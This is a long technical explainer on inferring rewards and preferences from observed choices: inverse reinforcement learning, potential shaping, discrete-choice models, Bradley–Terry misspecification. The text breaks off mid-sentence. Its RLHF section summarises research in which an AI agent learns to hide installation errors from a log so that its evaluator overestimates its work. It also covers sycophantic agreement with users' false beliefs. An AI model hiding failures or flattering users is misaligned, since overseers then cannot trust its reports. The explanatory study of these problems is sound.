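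r(s,a) + γ × [average of Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ × [average of V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The potentials of the next states cancel. The value of every action in s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so V(s) also falls by Φ(s), as we supposed, and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell described this change, called *potential shaping*, in 1999 for agents that always act optimally. Adding a constant to the utility of every option in a one-shot choice also left the probabilities unchanged, but in a sequence such constants can look like strong likes and dislikes for particular actions.

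Consider two states and two buttons. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state. With γ at 0.9 and potentials of 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, shaping turns a reward of zero everywhere into the following:

| State and button | Next state | Zero reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| State 1, switch | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
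| State 2, stay | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| State 2, switch | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

An agent with either reward function presses each button half the time in both states. The shaped agent gains 9 by switching out of state 1, but its later losses always cancel this gain. If it switches back at the next step, it loses 10, which is worth 9 when discounted by one step. If it stays in state 2 forever, it loses 1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting.

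Suppose the switch button in state 1 breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in state 1. The agent with zero reward is still indifferent. The shaped agent gets 9 for pressing switch and 0 for pressing stay, and neither choice affects its later rewards. Its log-odds in favour of switch are therefore 9, so it presses stay about once in 8,100 choices. An observer would have had no reason to expect this difference, however long they had watched both agents before the button broke.

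### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

One reward function fits any softmax agent perfectly and requires no knowledge of the environment:

r(s,a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s)

When the reward is log π(a|s), setting V(s) = 0 in every state makes the exponentials in the soft Bellman equation equal to the choice probabilities, which add up to one. The logarithm of one is zero, so V(s) = 0 solves the equation, and the policy is exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s). This reward describes an agent that never looks ahead and likes each action only as much as it tends to take it.

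For the traveller, the log-policy reward is −0.13 for buying the ticket and −2.13 for not buying it. Once she is on holiday she has no further choices, so her only action has probability 1 and reward log 1 = 0. This reward function predicts her purchases exactly but assigns no value to the holiday.

Cao and colleagues show that every reward function of the form r(s,a) that fits the policy can be written as

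r(s,a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v(s′)]

where v(s) can be any number for each state and turns out to be the agent's value for that state. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1). The n missing numbers are the values of the states. In the two-button example, four rewards are unknown and the choices supply two log-odds.

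### Predictions that do not need the true reward

This ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent then rank every possible policy in the same order. Someone building a machine to do the agent's job better in the same environment could therefore use any of them. If the agent always acts optimally, however, its behaviour shows which policy is best but, in all but the simplest environments, not how the others rank.

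Van der Laan and colleagues use the log-policy reward in this way. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies is correct whichever reward the observer uses. For the traveller, always buying beats never buying by 2 under her true reward, and by −0.13 − (−2.13) = 2 under the log-policy reward. The log-policy reward also correctly predicts what a softmax agent would do if someone removed some of its actions. The observer could predict what would happen if the switch button were removed, but not if it were still there and no longer worked.

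In practice the observer has to estimate the policy, for instance by training a classifier to predict the agent's actions. Flexible classifiers are usually biased towards smooth or cautious predictions, and an estimate computed directly from their output has the same bias. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction, averaged over the observed steps, that removes the largest part of this bias. The remaining error depends on products and squares of the estimation errors, so an error of 0.1 in the log-policy contributes on the order of 0.01. In large samples, the corrected estimate has valid confidence intervals that are as narrow as the data allow. The theory assumes that the agent takes every action with some minimum probability, which a very precise agent may not do. It also assumes that the discount factor is known, because it generally cannot be inferred from choices alone.

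### Why rewards fail to transfer

The shaped agent's behaviour after the button broke depended on whether it received the 9 for pressing the button, as the example assumed, or for arriving in state 2. If the 9 had been for arriving, pressing the broken button would have earned 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the agent would have stayed indifferent. While the button always works, pressing it and arriving in state 2 happen together, so the agent's choices cannot show which one is rewarded.

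If the reward can depend on the next state, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate treat this as a second source of ambiguity, alongside potential shaping. Because the average depends on the transition probabilities, a change in reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment can affect it in another.

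Even a small difference between environments can matter a great deal. Suppose a button fails 1% of the time, and we add a reward of 1,000 when it works and −99,000 when it fails. The addition averages zero, so the agent behaves as before. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the average becomes 980 − 1,980 = −1,000, and the agent stops pressing the button. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand would make the effect a thousand times larger, and it would still be impossible to detect from the original behaviour.

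A new discount factor causes trouble through potential shaping. In the two-button example, suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The shaped reward can be rewritten as

0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.5 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.4 × Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping for the new discount factor, so it has no effect on the agent's choices. The rest gives a reward of 4 for every step that ends in state 2. The shaped agent now moves to state 2 or stays there 98% of the time, while the agent with zero reward is still indifferent.

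Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are always possible. They define a distance between two reward functions, ranging from 0 to 1, that bounds how much an agent could lose by pursuing one when the other is correct. For any true reward, if a new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next.

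These worst-case results establish which rewards are consistent with the agent's choices. Most observers would dismiss a hidden penalty of 99,000 as far-fetched, often rightly, but they would be relying on their own expectations about what agents want. The risk of inferring the wrong reward is greater when the alternatives are less far-fetched, as when the agent might like either pressing the button or where it leads.

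### Watching the agent in a second environment

If the same agent acts in two environments, its reward has to explain both policies. Suppose an observer watches the shaped agent before and after the switch button in state 1 breaks. Afterwards both buttons in state 1 lead to the same place, so the log-odds of 9 are purely a difference in immediate reward. Before, the log-odds were 0, so the future must have cancelled this difference exactly:

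9 + 0.9 × [V(2) − V(1)] = 0

State 1 was therefore worth 10 more than state 2. Setting v(2) to 0 and v(1) to 10 in Cao and colleagues' formula gives rewards of 0.31 and 9.31 in state 1 and −0.69 and −9.69 in state 2. Subtracting 0.31 from each gives the true rewards of 0, 9, −1 and −10. The agent's choices don't determine this constant, just as they don't determine the zero point of utility.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that two environments, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if the observer can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same altered reward in both. *Identifiability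 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to experts who share one environment and differ only in their discount factors.

Even when rewards are identifiable, an observer may not be able to estimate them precisely. In the two-button example, the observer can easily tell the two agents apart using discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. With 0.9 and 0.89, the shaped agent would choose the button that leads to state 2 only 52.5% of the time under the lower discount factor. The observer would need about 1,600 choices in a state before this differed from an even split by two standard errors. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little small errors in the estimated policies change the solution.

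An observer can rarely change a person's discount factor. She could compare two people who differ in patience, but she would have to assume that they want the same things. Changing the consequences of a person's actions is usually easier.

An observer can also learn about rewards from how an agent behaves before a deadline. If the agent knows that its next step is the last and that nothing of value follows, only immediate rewards affect its choice. On its last step, the shaped agent would press switch in state 1 with log-odds of 9, just as it did when the button was broken. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour up to a known deadline identifies a reward that does not change over time, again up to a constant, if the agent's possible routes through the states are varied enough. The observer has to watch many episodes, because each has only one last step.

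### Assumptions about the reward

When only one environment is available, the observer can narrow the set of possible rewards by making an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends on the state and not on the action. The two buttons in state 1 then differ only in where they lead, so the observer can infer the difference in value between the states they lead to from the log-odds of the agent's choices. If the agent presses each button half the time, those states must have equal value and the same reward. This assumption rules out the shaped reward, which differs between the buttons.

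An agent's choices can be inconsistent with a reward that depends only on the state. If state 2 is worth more than state 1, the agent should favour switching in state 1 and staying in state 2, with equal log-odds. An agent that switched 73% of the time in both states could not have such a reward.

Even if the reward depends only on the state, an observer may not be able to recover it from behaviour. For example, if a guard alternates between day and night shifts whatever he does, and his discount factor is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day shift and subtracting 10 from every night shift leaves his behaviour unchanged. An observer therefore could not learn which shift he prefers. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, when each action has only one possible outcome, a reward that depends only on the state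 is identifiable exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. Day and night are not linked, because each shift leads only to the other.

Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by giving "do nothing" a reward of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this identifies the rest of the reward function, as does fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Setting one option to zero is a harmless convention in a one-shot choice, but in a sequence of decisions it is an assumption about the agent that may be false. If the observer sets "stay" to zero in both states of the two-button example, the only reward function that fits is zero everywhere. This is wrong for the shaped agent, which loses 1 by staying in state 2, but the observer would not discover the error until the button broke.

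### Agents whose preferences change with time

The soft Bellman equation assumes *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. People often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). The weight then falls much more steeply over the first step than over later ones, so an agent's preferences can reverse as time passes.

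Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. Before buying the membership, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

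Skalse and Abate describe three ways to handle this conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and does not buy. With softmax noise at precision 1, the naïve agent buys 73% of the time and the sophisticated agent 27%, although they have the same rewards.

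For naïve and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that choices determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. They also prove that, for all three types, the choices may not determine the reward precisely enough to predict what an exponential discounter with the same reward would do. In nearly every environment that must eventually end, this happens unless the exponential discount factor equals the observed agent's own discount for the first step of delay, which is 1/2 in the gym example. A similar failure occurred in the two-button example when γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

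This matters to an adviser who sees the gym-goer's impatience as a weakness and wants to help her act as a more consistent person with the same tastes would. He could not infer from her behaviour what the more consistent person would do, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how she discounts.

### Comparing whole trajectories

An observer can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking a person to compare complete courses of events, or *trajectories*, instead of watching single actions. If the person follows the logistic model, her choices reveal the differences between the trajectories' *returns*, meaning their discounted total rewards. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that these comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to one constant when the precision is known. The comparisons may not determine the reward of each step, but they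 do determine which policy is best, because a policy's value depends only on the returns of the trajectories it produces.

Short clips can reveal even more. Comparing one-step clips from state 1, a person with the shaped reward would prefer pressing "switch" by a margin of 9, while a person with zero reward would be indifferent. Their preferences differ only if they judge each clip just by what happens in it. If they also consider where the clip ends, both are indifferent again.

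All of this assumes that the person sees everything that matters. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains AI systems on such comparisons, people often see only part of what the system did. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and a person judges it by a log file. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If she thinks it unlikely that the agent hid an error, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

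The fitted model then describes how good a trajectory looks to the person, given her beliefs about what she cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what she sees, and the model leads to a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must do at least one of two things. It may make her overestimate its results more than the best policy would, as in the software example, or it may sacrifice real value to stop her underestimating them, for instance by filling the log with details she would rather not read.

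Modelling the person's beliefs correctly helps, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, and the person thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her comparisons then depend only on the average of the two returns. If the average is 6, both returns could be 6, or they could be −94 without the command and 106 with it. An agent trained on the second pair would always use the command. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can therefore change which policy is best. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the ambiguity disappears because a trajectory's return is a sum over its steps, and comparisons involving the same steps elsewhere provide the missing information.

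Lang and colleagues tested both approaches in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Finding out what a real evaluator believes is harder, since people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

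## Similar options, context effects and mixed populations

Even a person with all the relevant information can choose in ways that no set of utilities can reproduce under the softmax rule. Maximum likelihood estimation still assigns every option a utility, and an observer who sees only these estimates has no reason to distrust them.

The bus and bicycle example comes from an objection that Debreu raised against Luce's axiom in 1960. Debreu used recordings of classical music, but most authors now use buses. In the usual version, half of a town's travellers drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. We would expect half the travellers to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus, but the softmax rule predicts a third for each option.

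Suppose an observer records 100 choices before the blue bus arrives and 100 afterwards, and the travellers behave exactly as we would expect. Fitting one utility per option to all 200 choices gives:

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted utility | 0 | −0.29 | −0.54 |
| Predicted share before | 57% | 43% | |
| Predicted share after | 43% | 32% | 25% |

The predicted total for each option matches the actual total, as it always does at the maximum of the likelihood. But the observer would wrongly conclude that travellers prefer the car to both buses and that they prefer red paint to blue.

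The softmax rule makes this mistake because it gives each bus its own independent noise, so the second bus gets a separate chance of being chosen over the car. In fact, a traveller who feels like taking the bus today likes both buses more than usual.

### Near-duplicate paths

Engineers who infer people's goals from their movements often treat every possible path as an option and apply the softmax rule to the paths' rewards. Most paths have many near-copies, but some, such as a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, have few.

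In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters. In an online study, one group of participants chose between two equally long routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same map with two more routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right route. Given the first group's choices, the softmax rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. Fitting the rule to the second group alone gives the left route a utility 0.73 higher than that of a typical right route, while fitting it to the first group gives a utility 0.10 lower.

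Bobu and colleagues' alternative divides the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how many similar paths are available. The three routes on the right then have about the same combined weight as a single route, so the model predicts that 47.5% of people will still go left. The data are consistent with this, but the second group had only 37 people. Their choices are compatible with a true share going left of between about 25% and 57%, a range that barely excludes the softmax prediction.

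The observer also has to decide what makes two paths similar. Bobu and colleagues measure the distance between the paths' features, such as length. If the observer leaves out a feature that people care about, the model will treat paths as copies when people see them as different.

### Nested and mixed logit

Econometricians have two standard ways to repair the bus problem. In *nested logit*, the analyst sorts similar options into groups. The agent picks a group with probability proportional to its weight, where

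weight of a group = [sum of exp(u(x)/τ) over every option x in the group]^τ

The agent then picks option x within the group with probability proportional to exp(u(x)/τ). The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the noise in the group's options is more alike. If the car and both buses have a utility of 0, the car's weight is 1 and the buses' combined weight is 2^τ. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax rule, and two thirds of travellers take a bus. When τ is 0.5, 59% do, and as τ approaches 0, the share falls towards half.

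The extra parameter makes identification harder. Suppose an observer sees only choices from the full menu, with 50% driving and 25% on each bus. These frequencies fit both a τ near 0 with buses as good as the car and a τ of 1 with buses whose utility is 0.69 lower than the car's. If the company withdrew the blue bus, half the travellers would drive in the first case and two thirds in the second. Choices between the car and the red bus alone would distinguish the two cases, because they determine the red bus's utility without involving τ.

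Nested logit also depends on how the analyst groups the options. The softmax rule still holds within each group, so if the bus group includes an express and a local service, adding a copy of the express brings the original problem back.

*Mixed logit* assumes that each person follows the softmax rule with their own utilities, and averages the choice probabilities over the population. Suppose half the travellers prefer the car to any bus by 3 and half prefer any bus to the car by 3. Before the blue bus is introduced, they split evenly between car and bus. Afterwards, 47% drive and about 27% take each bus, which is close to what we expected. The analyst doesn't have to specify that the buses are similar, because each person already values them equally. In 2000, McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as the analyst wants.

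That flexibility means that different populations can produce the same pairwise choices. For example, suppose a population has two groups of equal size, one that gives A, B and C utilities of 3, 0 and −3, and another that gives them −3, 0 and 3. The groups' preferences cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so each option is chosen half the time, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent between all three. The two populations differ only when all three options are offered together, where the divided population picks B 5% of the time and the indifferent one picks it 33% of the time. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) cites a general result from 2018 that identifying even an equal mixture of two softmax models requires menus of two different sizes.

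An observer can more easily tell a divided population from an indifferent one if she knows which choices came from the same person. If she asks each person to choose between A and B twice, members of the divided population will repeat their first answer 91% of the time, while indifferent people will do so half the time.

### Decoys and other context effects

Nested and mixed logit are both random utility models, in which adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen, but people sometimes violate this rule. Suppose camera A is cheap and camera B takes better pictures, and shoppers split evenly between them. The shop then adds a *decoy*, a camera that costs more than B and takes slightly worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the decoy, but B's share can rise because B looks good next to it. Psychologists call this asymmetric dominance. They have also found a compromise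 effect, in which adding an extreme option makes a middle one more popular.

Seshadri and colleagues' *context-dependent model* lets each option on the menu raise or lower the utility of every other:

P(x) = exp(sum of u(x,z) over every other option z) / [the same exponential, summed over every option on the menu]

Here u(x,z) is the utility of x when z is the only alternative. Suppose u(A,B) and u(B,A) are both 0, so the shoppers split evenly between A and B. If the decoy adds 0.7 to B's utility and nothing to A's, and its own utility on the full menu is −3, then B's share rises from 50% to 66% and A's falls to 33%.

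With n options, this model has n × (n − 1) − 1 free parameters, compared with n − 1 for the softmax rule. With three options it has five, exactly enough to reproduce any set of choice frequencies from the three pairs and the full menu. It can therefore fit a complete reversal, in which people choose option a 80% of the time from {a, b, c} but only 11% of the time from {a, b}. With four or more options, the model rules out some sets of frequencies, because it assumes that the effects of several options on x add up.

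Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size cannot identify the parameters. For example, in pairwise data, adding the same amount to u(x,y) and u(y,x) doesn't change the choice probabilities. Choices from all menus of two different sizes are enough, unless those menus are the pairs and the full set.

The softmax rule is a special case of this model, so an observer can test the rule by checking whether the larger model fits significantly better. In simulations with six options, this test wrongly rejected the softmax rule slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended. A test against a model with separate utilities for every menu rejected it far too often unless the dataset was large.

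Seshadri and colleagues applied their test to surveys of travel around San Francisco containing 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 of how to get to the shops. It rejected the softmax rule with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The context-dependent model also predicted held-out choices better than the softmax rule or mixed logit did.

This is good evidence against the softmax rule but weaker evidence that the menu influenced anyone's choice. The rule describes a single agent, but the surveys pool many people, and the pooled choices of people who each follow the softmax rule violate it too. The menus also depended on what was available to each traveller. People without a car probably differ from car owners in other ways, so choices could vary with the menu because different people faced different menus. Mixed logit predicted choices less well, which counts against this explanation but does not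 rule it out if the mixed logit model ignored how menus relate to tastes.

In another dataset, people saw three nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. The softmax rule could not predict these choices well, because a beach stands out beside two mountains but not beside a mountain and another beach. The context-dependent model did predict them well. But every menu had three photographs, so the data did not uniquely determine the model's parameters, and Seshadri and colleagues used a ridge penalty to select one solution.

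### Cycles

A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73% of the time. Every option wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. An observer would conclude that the agent is indifferent, although it has a clear preference in every comparison.

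Some experiments have found that individual people choose in cycles. A cycle can also appear in pooled data even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Whose preferences the fit follows

A single score per option can also mislead when the population's preferences have no cycles. Suppose 30% of people value A over B by 4 and 70% value B over A by 1. On average, A is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. At precision 1, people in the smaller group choose A 98% of the time and the others choose it 27% of the time. Overall, A wins 48% of the comparisons, so B's score in the logistic model is 0.07 higher than A's.

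The fit ranks B first because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 4 is four times as strong as a preference of 1, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%. Averaging to 0.5 also requires a unit of utility to mean the same in both groups, and choice frequencies cannot show whether it does, as in the comparison of Anna with Ben.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered, their mood or the instructions they were following. They prove that if the data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating each of the others.

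This is because the fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. When all pairs appear equally often, an option with a higher score has better odds against every rival and therefore more expected wins, so the ranking by score has to match the ranking by actual wins.

As a result, an option that nobody ranks first can decide which option comes out on top. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes:

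| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Fitted | 42% | 78% | 82% |

B wins more comparisons in total, so the fit ranks it first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. People who favour A could also put it first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would leave A's average of 60% the highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label data for AI developers have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

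In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, is very valuable to a minority and slightly annoying to everyone else. If most users have high incomes, a reward model trained on their comparisons will score this information too low.

If the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds, the fit ranks options by their average utility. But in general, no method can recover even the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone. In the example with 30% and 70%, if nobody made mistakes, people who prefer A by 4 would answer exactly as if they preferred it by 1.

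Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They trained such models on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both together. The drop for the combined data correctly indicated that the models lacked relevant information.

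They then scored each answer by the bottom of its estimated range. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With this cautious scoring, one version of their method reduced the figure to 13%, but it was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. The estimated ranges also depend on the assumption that the utilities of the two answers vary independently. In the mixed logit example, everyone who loved A disliked C, and comparisons alone could not reveal that division in the population.

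### Which mixtures choices can identify

Choices from larger menus reveal more about a population, but even choices from every possible menu may not reveal which preferences occur together in the same people. Suppose everyone prefers hot drinks to cold ones, half prefer coffee to tea and half prefer cola to lemonade. The people who prefer coffee could all prefer cola, or they could all prefer lemonade. No single choice depends on both preferences, because people choose a cold drink only when no hot drink is available. The two populations therefore choose each drink at the same rate from any given menu. Recording each person's choice between coffee and tea and between cola and lemonade would distinguish them.

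One way to identify the mixture without linking choices to people is to assume that some rankings never occur. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, calculate how many rankings a model of n options can allow if choices from all menus are to identify the share of people with each ranking. The maximum is (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2:

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identifiable model can allow |
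| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

With nine options, the observer has to rule out more than 99.5% of the rankings before looking at the data.

Staying below the maximum does not guarantee identifiability, as the drinks example shows with only four rankings. Chambers and Turansick give a condition that does guarantee it. An observer can calculate from the choice frequencies what share of people would choose x from a certain menu but not from any larger menu that contains it. If only one of the allowed rankings fits, she has found that ranking's share. She can then set it aside and look for another. The condition requires that she can always find one, whichever rankings remain.

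In the drinks example, she cannot start, because two of the four rankings fit every such description. If she knew that no tea drinker prefers lemonade, the tea drinkers would all have the same ranking. She could then find their share of the population and use it to work out the shares of the other rankings.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

With unlimited data, a misspecified fit still settles on definite scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores give the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where the distance for a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q is

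p × log (p/q) + (1 − p) × log [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when q equals p and grows as the two differ more. Fitting the model minimises its average over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

Take the earlier agent that chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time, but suppose it chooses A over C only 70% of the time, instead of the 88% that a Bradley–Terry model would require. The best fit depends on how often the observer compares A with C:

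| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Equally many | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Ten times as many | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Actual frequency | 73% | 73% | 70% |

The fitted utility gap between A and B falls from 0.99 to 0.63 and then to 0.45, although the agent's behaviour is the same throughout. Two observers with unlimited data could reach different precise estimates because they compared different pairs. They could even disagree about which option is best. In the population where 60% rank the options A, B, C, the fit puts B first when all pairs appear equally often, but A first if most comparisons are between A and B.

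Conversely, a Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly without measuring anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens when a developer draws the "preferred" answer from one source and the "rejected" answer independently from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. An answer that the strong model gives three times as often as the weak one scores log 3, or about 1.10, whether or not people prefer it.

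Misspecification can also change the sign of a bias that a developer wants to detect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They measure bias in human comparisons as the average log-odds that people prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this average equals the difference between the average fitted rewards of the two kinds of answer.

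Their counterexample has two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.066. Three of the comparisons show why no scores fit well:

| | Actual | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b over d | 98% | 58% |
| d over c | 94% | 40% |
| c over b | 64% | 53% |

These preferences form a cycle. The average log-odds are positive only because of the 98% preference for b over d, which has log-odds of 3.9. But agreeing answers beat correcting ones only 48% of the time, which matches the sign of the fitted rewards. Whether these people are biased towards agreement therefore depends on whether a developer cares about how often agreement wins or by how much.

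Shapira and colleagues also prove that the fitted rewards must favour agreement if the average log-odds exceed ε / [δ × (1 − δ)]. Here ε is the model's average error in predicting choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and all the actual and predicted probabilities for those choices lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a preference as strong as 98%, δ can be at most 0.02. Average log-odds of 0.316 would then guarantee that the fitted rewards favour agreement only if the error were below about 0.6 percentage points, but in the counterexample the error is about 17 percentage points.

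## Wrong or unknown models of how the agent decides

Nobody has a perfect model of how people decide, so an observer who infers goals from choices needs to know how much errors in the model affect the inferred goals. If the inferred reward improves steadily as the model improves, she can refine the model until the reward is good enough. But if a tiny flaw can produce a completely wrong reward, she can never be sure she has refined the model enough. Researchers have proved theorems supporting both possibilities.

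### A tiny quirk and a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove the pessimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a construction that works roughly as follows. An agent picks a number between 0 and 1. The observer knows that the agent's utility is either 2 times the number or −2 times the number, but not which. She assumes the softmax rule at precision 1 and sees the agent choose 0.9 once. Under that rule, an agent that likes high numbers is about five times as likely to choose near 0.9 as one that likes low numbers, so she infers that this agent likes high numbers.

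In fact the agent likes low numbers, but it chooses numbers in an interval one millionth wide around 0.9 about eight times as often as the softmax rule predicts. Agents that like high numbers don't have this quirk, so an observer who knew about it would correctly infer that the agent likes low numbers. Yet the quirk affects fewer than 3 choices in a million.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model of the agent, an arbitrarily small deviation from that model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the agent was most likely to take.

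The construction fits the quirk to data the observer has already collected. An agent with this quirk would pick a number below 0.5 in 73% of its choices, so an observer with an ordinary sample would soon correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues also consider such cases unlikely in practice. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but it does not show that typical datasets are misleading.

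### When the error stays small

Hong and colleagues' optimistic result limits the error if the log-likelihood has a sharp enough peak. With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's actual choices and the choices that the observer's model predicts for the true reward. The observer picks the reward that fits best. It can fit better than the true reward by at most D, because a divergence is never below zero. Now suppose the log-likelihood is *strongly concave*, meaning that at a distance d from its peak it has fallen by at least (c/2) × d² for some positive constant c. Then

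(c/2) × d² ≤ D, so d² ≤ 2D/c

where d is the distance between the parameters of the inferred reward and those of the true one. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. Hong and colleagues also state the bound as an average over finite datasets, but the last step of their proof treats one term as a divergence, and so as never negative, when it can be negative.

For a choice between two options, c is the smallest value of p × (1 − p) over the utility gaps the observer considers possible. Suppose the true gap is 2, so the softmax rule predicts that the agent will choose the better option 88% of the time, but some bias lowers this to 80%. The observer infers a gap of log 4, or 1.39, which is 0.61 too small. If she considers gaps from 0 to 2, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.71. If she considers gaps up to 5, it guarantees only 2.8, because the log-likelihood curves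 much less at large gaps, where the softmax rule predicts very consistent choices.

Strong concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best first step if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees the agent move up, the parameter could be in either range, and a slight error in her model could move the best fit from one to the other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that strong concavity is an opaque condition and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

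For some biases, Hong and colleagues also bound D itself. If the agent's discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′, D is at most

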